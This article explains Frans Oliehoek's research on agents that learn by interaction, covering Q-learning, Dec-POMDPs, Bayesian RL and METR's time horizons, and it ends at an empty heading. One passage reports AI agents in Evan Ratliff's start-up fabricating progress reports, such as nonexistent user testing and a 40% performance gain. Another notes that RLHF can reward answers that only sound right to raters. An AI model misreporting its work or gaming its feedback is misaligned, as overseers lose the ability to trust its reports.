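# Frans Oliehoek on human-AI collaboration and agents that learn by interaction

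## Who Frans Oliehoek is and the ideas his views rest on

Frans Oliehoek is Professor of Interactive Learning and Decision Making at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. He argues that an AI system that acts in the world must keep learning as it acts, because the world changes and contains people and other machines that respond to what the system does. He summarised this view in the title of his inaugural speech on 5 June 2026, "AI should Interact! (Because the world is not a static data set)".

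Oliehoek explains the reasoning behind it on his home page. To make intelligent decisions, an agent needs a model, an internal description of how its surroundings behave. Such models are hard to learn, and in a changing world an agent may never have a perfect one. It therefore has to act on an imperfect model, keep track of how uncertain its predictions are, and improve the model as it acts, which sometimes means giving up immediate reward to learn something. His stated long-term goal is a "collaborative AI scientist".

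### Career and published record

According to the biography on his website, Oliehoek took a master's degree in AI (2005) and a doctorate in computer science (2010) at the University of Amsterdam. His thesis was about planning for teams of agents that see only part of their surroundings. He did postdoctoral research at MIT from 2010 to 2012 and then moved to Maastricht University, where he became an assistant professor on a temporary contract in 2013. From 2014 he held two posts at once, one in Amsterdam on a Dutch research fellowship and one at the University of Liverpool. TU Delft hired him as an associate professor in 2018 and promoted him to full professor in July 2025.

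At Delft he leads the Sequential Decision Making group with Matthijs Spaan. He also co-founded and directs the ELLIS Unit Delft, the local branch of a European network of machine learning researchers. According to TU Delft's announcement, the unit started in 2019 under Robert Babuska, with support from Oliehoek and Jens Kober. ELLIS says the unit now has more than 40 researchers.

His home page also lists him as "(co-) editor-in-chief" of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), but his TU Delft profile still lists him as an associate editor. Northwestern Engineering's *Elkind Reflects on Her Role as JAIR Editor-in-Chief* names three editors-in-chief, none of them Oliehoek. The editors-in-chief serve staggered four-year terms, so a recent changeover could explain the mismatch.

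Anyone quoting Oliehoek needs to check who wrote the words. The papers he wrote alone, his website and his filmed inaugural lecture give his views directly. His slides are also his own, but they are speaking notes, and he often uses an exclamation mark in them where a paper would need an argument. He shares responsibility for the claims in co-authored papers. University news items and project texts are even less direct evidence of his views. Taylor Stone, the coordinator of the Delft unit, wrote ELLIS's 2026 account of it, and a vacancy in AcademicJobs' *Delft University of Technology Jobs*, for a postdoc in the Hybrid Intelligence research project, describes a plan that Oliehoek shares with a second supervisor.

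### Agents, policies and rewards

In *Adaptive agents and interactive learning*, the slides of a January talk in Utrecht, Oliehoek (2026) defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He takes this definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. It covers both traffic-light controllers and Mars rovers. Every agent needs a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation.

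A programmer can write an agent's behaviour by hand. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman published a theory of how people reason about what to do, in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Programmers turned it into a design for software agents that choose from a library of ready-made plans. Oliehoek objects that behaviour is often too hard to write down, because the programmer has to trade early gains against later ones over many time steps, and allow for actions that go wrong and facts the agent cannot see. The alternative is what he calls "programming via rewards", in which the designer attaches numbers to outcomes and leaves a computer to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Somebody still has to do the hard work of choosing rewards that capture what people want.

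The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). At each time step, the agent sees exactly which state it is in. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there. Both assumptions are strong. For example, a robot's camera cannot see through walls, so the robot may not know exactly which state it is in.

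A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. A reward that arrives at step *t* is worth γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies four steps away is worth 0.66 now, and the same reward twenty steps away is worth only 0.12. The value of a policy π is the discounted reward it earns in total, averaged over everything that chance might do:

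V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

The best policy is the one with the highest value.

### The toolbox example

Oliehoek's teaching example is a robot on a grid of fifteen squares. It has to pick up a toolbox on square 15, at the right end of the top row. Doing so earns a reward of 1, moving earns nothing, every move succeeds, and γ is 0.9. The task is to work out how much each square is worth to a robot that starts there and acts as well as possible.

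The calculation runs backwards from the goal and uses the Bellman optimality equation, which goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′), where V∗(s) is the largest Q∗(s, a) over all actions *a*

Here Q∗(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and behaving optimally afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states (the sum over s′). The value of a state is the value of the best action available in it.

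On square 15 the best action is to pick up the toolbox, so the square is worth 1. On square 14 the robot can move right, which earns nothing and leads to square 15 for certain:

Q∗(14, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Square 13 is one step further back and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. By the same calculation, squares 12 and 11 are worth 0.73 and 0.66. These numbers determine the robot's policy, which is to go right, because the best action along this row is always the one that leads to the larger number.

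Computer scientists call this backward calculation dynamic programming. For bigger problems, an agent can instead use its model to try out sequences of actions from its current state. The number of possible futures soon becomes unmanageable, so a method such as Monte Carlo tree search examines only a sample of them. Oliehoek describes both approaches as forms of reasoning.

### From planning to reinforcement learning

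Both approaches need the transition probabilities and the rewards in advance. In *Interactive Learning and Decision Making*, a short overview of his research, Oliehoek (2018) calls this planning, where the agent is given a complete and accurate model and only has to deduce what to do. He considers this rare. Far more often, he says, the model is incomplete or wrong, and the agent has to adapt it or learn from scratch. This is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent learns a policy from the rewards that follow its own actions. On his research page, Oliehoek stresses that by RL he means this problem, not a narrow set of techniques for solving it.

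He draws the line between planning and learning more strictly than many of his colleagues. Researchers often describe training in a simulator as learning, but in the 2018 overview he treats it as a kind of planning if the simulator is accurate, because the programmer can reset it to any state at will, which nobody can do with a city's traffic. He is less strict in the 2026 slides, which list two more reasons to use RL. A problem may be too large for planning, and a learning agent can adapt when the world changes.

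The best-known RL technique is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan described in a 1992 paper. The agent starts with a table of guesses Q(s, a), one for every pair of state and action, and begins to act. After each step it knows the state it was in, the action it took, the reward *r* it received and the state s′ where it ended up. It then corrects one entry in the table:

Q(s, a) := (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

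The expression in square brackets is a new estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action a′ according to the current guesses. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old guess moves towards the new estimate. The update is the Bellman equation with experience in place of the probabilities.

The slides give only the formula, but the toolbox row is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, every guess starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the robot repeatedly walks from square 11 to square 15 and picks up the toolbox. On the first walk, the four moves to the right change nothing, since every guess ahead of the robot is still 0. Only the pickup's entry rises, to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second walk, the move from square 14 leads to a square with a positive guess, so the entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about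 0.23.

| After walk | Square 11 | Square 12 | Square 13 | Square 14 | Square 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| True value | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

Information about the toolbox moves back one square per walk. After five successful walks, the guess for square 11 is 0.02. The true value is 0.66, which a planner with a correct model computes in a single sweep. A learning method's sample complexity is the amount of experience it needs before it performs well. Five walks are easy to collect with a robot in an empty room, but much harder if each one takes up a colleague's afternoon.

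The example also helps to explain why Oliehoek thinks that agents need models, because Q-learning does not build one. By the end of its first walk, the robot has seen that each move right works and that there is a toolbox at the end of the row. A robot that recorded those facts as a model could run the Bellman equation on them and arrive at 0.66 for square 11 straight away. But if somebody moves the toolbox, the recorded model is wrong, and a robot that relies on it completely will walk to an empty square. This is why Oliehoek insists that an agent should know how uncertain its model is and keep correcting it.

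In a small environment, where a table can hold every state and action, Q-learning's guesses are guaranteed to converge to the true values as long as the agent explores enough. Oliehoek remarks on how little this assumes, since the same few lines work in any MDP, which makes Q-learning a "general purpose learner". But the guarantee only covers learning with a table, and no table can hold every screen an Atari game might show. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues therefore replaced the table with a neural network that took in images of 84 by 84 pixels. Their system played well and excited a lot of people, but Oliehoek points out that Q-learning with neural networks can diverge, meaning that the guesses never settle.

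### Learning from a fixed data set

The form of machine learning most people know is supervised learning, which uses a fixed data set of examples labelled with the right answers. The system adjusts itself to reduce a loss function, a number that measures its errors. Its answers don't affect which example comes next, whereas each move the toolbox robot makes determines what it will see. A robot that always goes right never discovers what is on the other rows, and if it forms a habit early, it may never find a better route. So an RL agent sometimes has to try actions that look second-best to find out whether they are.

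Oliehoek uses language models to show the limits of learning from fixed data sets. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in existing text. Good examples are scarce for some tasks, such as summarising a whole book, so developers then ask people to judge the model's own attempts and reward the answers they prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Oliehoek's view, many common objections to language models, such as that their data are biased or that they are not creative, are really objections to supervised learning. His argument is stronger for creativity than for bias, because the people who rate the answers have biases of their own and the training rewards those too.

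RLHF also meets only half of his demand, because his claim is about agents that keep learning once they are at work. A language model trained this way learns from the results of its own actions, but if its developers stop training it before release, it learns nothing from what happens afterward.

### Three overlapping circles

Oliehoek introduced the name Interactive Learning and Decision Making for his field in the 2018 overview. He took the word "interactive" from the Oxford dictionary and defined interaction as a two-way flow of influence. On that definition even a solitary robot interacts. It changes its surroundings, and they in turn change its situation and what it knows. The 2026 slides give company a more prominent place. They show the field as the area where three circles overlap:

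| Part of the diagram | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Learning from data, including tasks that need only a single answer |
| Sequential decision making | Acting coherently over many steps under uncertainty |
| Interacting with others | Dealing with people and other agents |
| Overlap of machine learning and sequential decision making | Reinforcement learning |
| Overlap of all three | Interactive learning and decision making |

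On his home page, he instead places the field between AI, machine learning and game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide). Each of these descriptions adds something to RL as the toolbox example presents it.

Suppose a person also walks about the toolbox room and sometimes carries the toolbox off. The probabilities P(s′ | s, a) now depend partly on what that person does. If the person has fixed habits, and the robot can see where both the person and the toolbox are, Q-learning can treat those habits as part of the environment. Learning is harder if the person watches the robot and changes habits in response, because the values the robot has learned are based on the person's old habits.

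## The formal argument: why agents must learn about the world and about each other

When a person changes habits in response to a robot, the robot has to work out how its own behaviour will affect what the person does. In *Interactive Learning and Decision Making*, Oliehoek gives a general argument about how researchers should approach such problems. The paper states most steps of the argument without proof, but other work, much of it his own, fills in the details.

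### Three kinds of uncertainty

The argument starts from Oliehoek's definition of interaction as a two-way flow of influence. To choose well, an agent must anticipate the influence in both directions, and it can be unsure about three things. It may not know what its action will do, because a wheel can slip (outcome uncertainty). It may not know the current situation, because its sensors are limited (state uncertainty). And it may not know what other agents will do (agent uncertainty). Oliehoek writes that ignoring these uncertainties can lead to "arbitrary poor behavior".

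He gives no example, but Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, is one. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) describes two agents in a hallway with two doors. A treasure is behind one door and a tiger is behind the other. At each step, an agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen, and an agent that listens hears the tiger on the wrong side 15% of the time.

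Suppose a single agent treats whatever it hears as fact and opens a door after listening once. If the treasure is worth 10 and the penalty for finding the tiger is L, the agent earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × L on average, which is −6.5 when L is 100 and −141.5 when L is 1,000. The loss grows without limit as L increases, whereas an agent that never opens a door incurs only the small penalty for listening.

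A second agent makes the problem harder because the pair gets a higher reward if both open the correct door at the same time, but neither knows what the other has heard. If their errors are independent, they hear different sides 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of the time.

Oliehoek is right that an agent can lose by ignoring uncertainty about outcomes, but how much it loses depends on the problem. In the toolbox room, every move succeeds, so a robot that ignores this uncertainty loses nothing.

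### The Dec-POMDP

Oliehoek concludes that researchers need a mathematical framework that can represent all three uncertainties. The one he uses is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which describes a team whose members share one reward but act on their own incomplete observations. It has nine components:

| Component | Meaning | In Dec-Tiger |
|---|---|---|
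| D | The agents | Two agents |
| S | The possible states | Tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| A | The joint actions, one action per agent | 3 × 3 = 9 combinations |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | The tiger stays put until an agent opens a door, and then its position is random again |
| R | The reward, which the whole team shares | Treasure, tiger penalty, small cost of listening |
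| Ω | The joint observations, one per agent | Each agent hears "left" or "right" |
| O | The probability of each joint observation | Each agent hears correctly 85% of the time if both listen, and learns nothing otherwise |
| h | The horizon, or number of steps | Chosen by the designer |
| b⁰ | The probabilities of the starting states | 50% each |

T represents outcome uncertainty and O represents state uncertainty. Agent uncertainty arises because each agent chooses its action without seeing what the others see. The model has no separate communication channel, but a designer can add actions that serve as messages. These messages have no meaning at first, and the best joint policy would give them one. If communication is perfect and carries no penalty, the agents do best to broadcast everything they observe, which lets the team plan like a single agent.

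The Dec-POMDP is based on what Oliehoek calls the "objective" view, in which a designer chooses a policy for every member of the team. In the "subjective" view, a single agent makes its own decisions and treats the others as part of its environment. A designer who wants a robot to work with people has to take the subjective view, because nobody can choose the people's policies for them.

The subjective view works as long as the agent predicts the others accurately enough. In one approach, the interactive POMDP, the agent reasons about what the others think, including what they think about the agent itself, but this takes a lot of computation. A rougher prediction is often enough. For example, a robot that cleans a warehouse needs to know which dirty spots its teammates will clean, but not which teammate will clean each spot.

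### How hard the general problem is

A single agent that cannot see the state can keep a belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states, and forget everything else it has seen without losing any reward. Nobody has found such a summary for the members of a team, and Oliehoek notes that there may not be one. In general, a team member has to base each action on its whole history of observations.

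This makes the number of policies grow very fast. In Dec-Tiger, an agent makes its first decision before it has heard anything. It can have two different histories at the second step and four at the third, so a three-step policy has to specify 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 actions. With three choices for each action, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic policies (ones with no random choices). Two agents have 2,187² joint policies, or about 4.8 million.

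| Steps | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | about 4.8 million |
| 4 | about 14 million | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves that Dec-POMDPs are hard even for methods that don't go through every candidate policy. It shows that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon has a joint policy that earns at least a given reward is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and "complete" means that no other problem in the class is harder. It follows that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. In the worst case, an algorithm will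 most likely need doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. By comparison, polynomial time is enough for an MDP, and exponential time is enough for a single agent with limited sensors.

Their proof also helps show where the difficulty comes from. They start with a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete, in which a huge grid must be covered with tiles that obey rules about which tiles may be neighbours. They turn it into a task for two agents. Each agent sees one position on the grid and has to name a tile for it, and the team receives a penalty if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same complete and valid tiling. Finding the best joint policy therefore means solving the puzzle.

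Oliehoek says that many researchers avoid frameworks like this because "they are intractable". He thinks this "misses the point", because the difficulty comes from having to decide under uncertainty and remains without the framework. Writing down a Dec-POMDP doesn't commit anyone to solving it exactly. He accepts that the complexity results rule out optimal solutions in the most general cases, and recommends studying special cases, approximations and heuristics. But he warns against pretending that the uncertainties don't exist, which he thinks may bring the fastest improvement now but limit progress in the long run.

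This is a good reply about the general problem, but a practical task may be much easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified classes of team problems that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. One feature they studied is whether each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state. They also found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they considered, presumably because the worst case includes problems where messages carry too large a penalty to be worth sending.

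The worst case can also be a poor guide to typical cases. On many test problems, Oliehoek and colleagues' exact method solved for far longer horizons than doubly exponential growth would suggest. It also produced the first optimal solutions to general Dec-POMDPs with more than three agents, which shows how small the exactly solvable problems were. Approximate methods could already handle hundreds of agents, but nobody could tell how far their solutions were from optimal. Even finding a solution within a fixed distance of optimal is NEXP-complete.

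### What one agent needs to know about another

Much of Oliehoek's own work is on making these problems smaller. One approach is influence-based abstraction, in which an agent replaces a teammate's policy with a description of that policy's effects on the agent's own part of the problem. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) introduces the idea with the example of a waiter, who needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it.

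Traffic lights show how much this can save. Suppose crossing A sends cars down a road to crossing B. At each step, the lights at A give green to the road towards B, to the side road, or to pedestrians. There is always a queue at A, and only the first setting sends cars to B. Over three steps, A has 3³ = 27 possible schedules. But the controller at B only needs to know whether cars arrive at each step, so it should respond the same way to any two schedules that produce the same pattern of arrivals. That leaves 2³ = 8 cases. Over ten steps, 59,049 schedules reduce to 1,024 patterns.

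The method first computes the influence, which here is the probability of cars arriving at B at each step. That probability may depend on what has already happened at B, so the controller has to remember the relevant part of its own history. The method then builds a small model of crossing B with this influence as an input, and computes B's best policy from that model. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that this policy is exactly as good as one computed from a model of both crossings.

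The proof assumes that the designer knows the full model and the other agent's policy. Even then, the influence can be too hard to compute in complex problems. One alternative is to assume the most favourable influence the other agents could have, which gives an upper limit on what the team could achieve. Oliehoek reports in *Interactive Learning and Decision Making* that such a limit showed that a heuristic solution for a 50-agent test problem was essentially optimal. In *Model-based RL and Abstraction*, the slides of a March talk, Oliehoek (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Suau and colleagues that used approximate influence to train controllers for 100 simulated intersections.

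### Planning with what the agent does not know

A robot that meets a new colleague has no policy to work from and must learn how the colleague behaves. One way to do this is Bayesian RL, in which the agent keeps probabilities over possible models and uses them to plan.

Suppose a partner turns left in three out of four trials. If the robot initially considers every probability of a left turn equally plausible (a uniform prior), its estimate is calculated as if it had already seen one left turn and one right turn. After the four trials its counts are 4 and 2, so it estimates the chance of a left turn at 4/6, or 0.67. If it had seen 300 left turns in 400 trials, the estimate would be 301/402, or 0.75. One more right turn would lower the first estimate to 0.57 and barely change the second. The counts therefore determine both the estimate and how much new evidence would change it.

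Bayesian RL adds these counts to the state. Each action leads to a new situation and new counts with probabilities the agent can calculate, so the learning problem becomes a planning problem. An agent that solves it will explore when it expects to gain more reward later than it gives up now, without needing a separate rule for exploration.

For example, suppose the robot has to hand tools to its partner. Leaving a tool on the bench works 55% of the time, as the robot knows from long experience. It has never tried handing one over directly, so with a uniform prior it puts the chance of success at 50%. If only one tool is left, the bench is better. With two tools left, using the bench twice gives 1.10 successes on average. If the robot tries the direct way first, a success raises its estimate to 2/3 and it does the same again, while a failure sends it back to the bench:

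0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

So the robot should try the option that looks worse. The gain is tiny with two tools, but it grows when the robot has more work left to do.

This is the best possible behaviour only if the prior is sensible. The counts in the example also assume that the partner's tendencies stay the same, so a robot whose partner is learning too would need a model of how the partner changes. The enlarged planning problem is also hard to compute because, according to *Efficient Exploitation of Factored Domains in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, it grows exponentially with the size of the original one. If the agent cannot see the state, it doesn't know for certain which count to raise.

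### Learning with a simplified model

In *Abstraction for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2025), Starre, Katt and colleagues, including Oliehoek, tried to reduce this burden by leaving things out of the model. Oliehoek and Marco Loog also supervised Starre's doctoral thesis, *Lost in abstraction* (2025), which describes the method and its tests in detail.

The method describes the state with variables, such as the robot's position and the weather. The agent doesn't know which variables affect which, so it keeps many guesses, each with a diagram of causes and a table of counts. It plans with a simplified version of each guess. The smallest version keeps only the variables that directly affect the reward. A middle version adds the variables that seem to influence those.

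Leaving out a variable means merging the counts for its different values. In one test, a robot moves more reliably when it wears boots. Its initial counts are 8 moves and 2 failures with boots, and 4 moves and 6 failures without. Adding these together gives 12 moves and 8 failures, which would make the robot twice as confident for no good reason, so the method halves them to 6 and 4.

Starre ran the method on four simulated tasks. In one, a robot crosses a grid where only its position and the rain affect its movement, but the state also contains 80 irrelevant yes-or-no variables, which makes about 6 × 10²⁵ possible states. With 20 milliseconds of planning time, the results were:

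| Model used for planning | Simulated futures | Average return over the first 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2,433 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 2,360 | 0.30 |
| Full | 440 | 0.25 |

Speed was only part of the reason, because the smallest model also did best when every model ran 2,000 simulations. It had less to learn and could use each experience more fully. It left out the rain, so it never learned that one tile was easier to cross in wet weather, and the agent went around that tile. The full model learned this and overtook the smallest one, but only after a long time.

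In another task, a robot had to get through a door, and the smallest model left out too much. It contained only the robot's position, so the robot could not learn that a button opened the door and mostly rammed the door until it gave way. The robot learned to pick the lock sooner with the middle model than with the full model, but with the full model it caught up and then did better by learning to use the button. Starre acknowledges that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a particular simplification will help.

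The task closest to collaboration had a simulated teacher who cared about the settings of three items in a room. The agent worked out what the teacher wanted within about ten episodes. But the teacher's preferences were fixed, and no real person took part in any of the tests, so the results provide little evidence about partners who adapt.

These results fit what Oliehoek now says on his home page, that agents will never have perfect models and must improve the ones they have while acting. An incomplete model can be more useful than a complete one while experience is scarce, but an agent that cannot extend it can get stuck at a door. Some theory also supports using simplified models. Many proofs that agents can learn good models assume that the agent sees the true state, but a simplified model breaks that assumption because it lumps different situations together. In his 2025 talk, Oliehoek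 presented a 2023 result showing that, for one learning algorithm, the agent still loses only a limited amount of reward if the simplification is good enough.

### Success without explicit models

The main evidence against Oliehoek's view is that agents have done well without explicit models. The same talk gives three examples. An agent learned each Atari game from the equivalent of 38 days of play. Agents for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, trained for ten months on an estimated 9.7 trillion steps. The last generation of agents in XLand, a collection of simulated games, trained on more than 100 billion steps. Dota 2 is the hardest to reconcile with his view, because it involves teammates, opponents and hidden information, which he says agents need to reason about. But AlphaGo supports his view, because it searches ahead using the rules of Go, which are a perfect model of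 the game.

Oliehoek's answer is based on sample complexity: he says that people "will not give us billions of attempts", and that agents which learn a model may need far fewer. This argument is persuasive for a robot with one colleague but weaker for language models. In his January 2026 slides, Oliehoek himself points out that they interact with people on a massive scale and that RLHF could in theory make them general purpose learners. Their developers can collect billions of attempts, but each user provides only a few, so the models still have to adapt quickly to any one person.

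The formal results don't settle this dispute. The NEXP result applies to every method, so a neural network can't solve all Dec-POMDPs efficiently, but it may play a particular game very well. The theory of beliefs shows that a single agent can act optimally by tracking probabilities, but not that it has to store them explicitly. A network with a memory might learn to do something equivalent.

Oliehoek also uses the word "model" for two things. In 2018 he was mostly defending the researcher's mathematical description of a problem, and he said that using one does not commit the designer to a learning method that reconstructs the hidden state. His home page makes a stronger claim, that the agent itself needs a model. To support the stronger claim, he needs evidence that agents with explicit models learn faster from limited experience, and for agents that work with people, this includes models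 of the people. In *Interactive Learning and Decision Making* he called learning such models one of the "grand challenges" of the field, and suspected that progress would require shared benchmark tasks and ready-made models for researchers to build on.

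## Talks and interviews: what autonomous agents lack and how they might stay aligned

Oliehoek made the argument about limited experience publicly long before language models could act as agents. In 2017 a computer beat the world's top-ranked Go player. In *Can computers figure out what's important?* (2018), TU Delft's news service asked whether the same techniques could solve real problems, such as making the best use of crowded city roads, and wrote, "For Frans Oliehoek, the answer is no."

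That flat "no" is the university's wording, from an item advertising an article about his research project. The project started from the idea that the real world is too complex to model in detail, so computers have to pick out what matters instead. This is the thinking behind influence-based abstraction. According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, he planned to test it on traffic lights for an entire city and on robots that collect orders in a large warehouse. Both tests were to be simulations, so even good results would not have shown how well agents learn outside a simulator.

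His own words two months later were more careful. In TU Delft's *Can computers improve themselves?* (2019), he objects that current methods need "millions and millions of games". He calls it "very questionable" how far they can learn in the real world, and says that a robot placed in a real situation "wouldn't necessarily work". The time required supports his doubts, since a million one-hour attempts would take a robot 114 years.

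Oliehoek later narrowed the claim. In *Learning and using models for controlling complex environments*, an undated talk abstract, he credits RL with real applications such as chip design and power grid control, but complains that nearly all of them need a fast, accurate simulator that can supply huge numbers of trials.

In 2025 TU Delft interviewed Oliehoek, Jens Kober and Geert-Jan Houben, who leads the university's AI programme. The interview is still available on myScience as *Bringing machine learning into the real world*. In it, Oliehoek describes a neural network that a company built to predict how far salt water enters canals. The network does well on the company's data, but he doubts whether it would work if the climate changed or new infrastructure were built. He proposes repeated testing and refinement in real conditions, and wants regulation that allows such tests while imposing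 safeguards. Houben says in the same interview that machine learning "cannot fully replace human judgment".

In that interview, researchers do the refining. Oliehoek's stronger claim is that the agent should improve itself as it works, an idea he summed up in the title of his inaugural speech. His website describes the speech as a high-level overview of his research and plans.

### A company of AI employees

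He made the stronger claim in most detail in Utrecht on 30 January 2026. His main example was a company that the journalist Evan Ratliff had staffed with AI agents. One of them, a chief technology officer called Ash, phoned Ratliff to say that user testing was finished and mobile performance was up 40%. There had been no user testing, and the development team Ash mentioned didn't exist.

Oliehoek concluded that such agents can't operate coherently for long. He calls the missing ability long-term autonomy and says it requires an agent to adapt to new information, and therefore to learn from its experiences. He added that Ratliff's agents "did not seem to be doing this".

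Ratliff's account supports part of this diagnosis. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff says the agents had trouble remembering things, and would give a human intern a task and later forget they had asked. Ratliff guesses that about 10% of what they reported was made up. But they also built an app that watches videos for people tempted to procrastinate and emails them a summary. The app has "a decent number of users".

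Learning is a more obvious remedy for forgetting than for making things up. An agent with a perfect memory can still invent things, and if it stores its inventions, it may later treat them as facts. Clearer Thinking, a podcast that also interviewed Ratliff, raises this danger for agents whose memory is "a growing log". Learning could even make an agent invent things more often if it is rewarded when its boss sounds pleased on the phone.

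Oliehoek does not oppose autonomy, and his examples of useful agents require it. A Mars rover has very limited contact with Earth, smart traffic lights have to run constantly, and lives may depend on a robot in a disaster area. He complains that agents get such jobs before they can adapt.

He is also less dismissive of language models than the Ratliff story suggests. He has said that RLHF could in theory make them general purpose learners, and he told the Utrecht audience that the newer "reasoning models" can be seen as searching through possibilities, as AlphaGo does. Overall, he called language models "hit and miss" as agents, with big improvements from reasoning and RL.

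"In theory" matters here because of how RLHF works. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the raters' choices. A common formula is:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. The developers then use RL to train the language model to give high-scoring answers. Oliehoek notes in parentheses that the model may therefore learn to satisfy the reward that "big tech" derives from people's feedback. An answer that sounds right to a hurried rater can score well, as Ash's progress report would have if Ratliff hadn't known better.

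### Long tasks and learning on the job

Ratliff started the company in June 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The evaluation group METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November 2026 results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon in METR's original chart doubled every four months, or eightfold in a year. The update adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

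If Oliehoek's claim is that language models can't stay coherent over a long task, this trend counts against it. The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at ten hours could then really be as short as four hours or as long as 23.

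Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a rover, though. An agent that succeeds at each task 50% of the time will complete five in a row only 3% of the time, if the failures are independent. Agents may also do much worse at ordinary work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of task length based on METR's scale with data from inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated tasks were 33 times as long as those that models managed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

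Models also did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. According to the article, RL works best when a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Both problems apply when success means that a colleague found an agent helpful over the past month.

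The larger gap in the evidence concerns learning. METR tests models on separate tasks, so its results show how much a model can do in one assignment, but not whether it does the tenth assignment for the same person better than the first. A language model can adapt during a task because it reads the results of its earlier steps. Afterwards, it keeps only what it or its operator has written down, unless the developers train it again.

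Written notes might be enough for an agent to learn. In the Bayesian RL of the previous section, an agent learns by updating its counts, while the algorithm that plans with them stays the same. By that standard, an unchanging language model is learning if it keeps accurate notes and acts on them. Testing how well this works would require following such an agent through weeks of related work with the same people.

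Waymo's driverless taxis are a better test of Oliehoek's demand because they already do one of the jobs on his list, and a taxi service without drivers is long-term autonomy by any ordinary standard. They operate in 13 areas of the United States, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo's cars failed where the road had changed. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes cars that repeatedly drove into active construction zones and one that tried to pass a police traffic break. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which had been available in five of the 13 areas.

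Oliehoek's argument predicts this kind of trouble, because a construction zone makes a car's existing model of the road wrong. But the case also shows that a driverless service can run in many places if engineers do much of the adapting. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, followed by software changes, but the incidents continued. Cars that learned on the road might have adapted sooner, but a regulator would have to approve a driving system whose behaviour keeps changing.

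### Fetching the coffee

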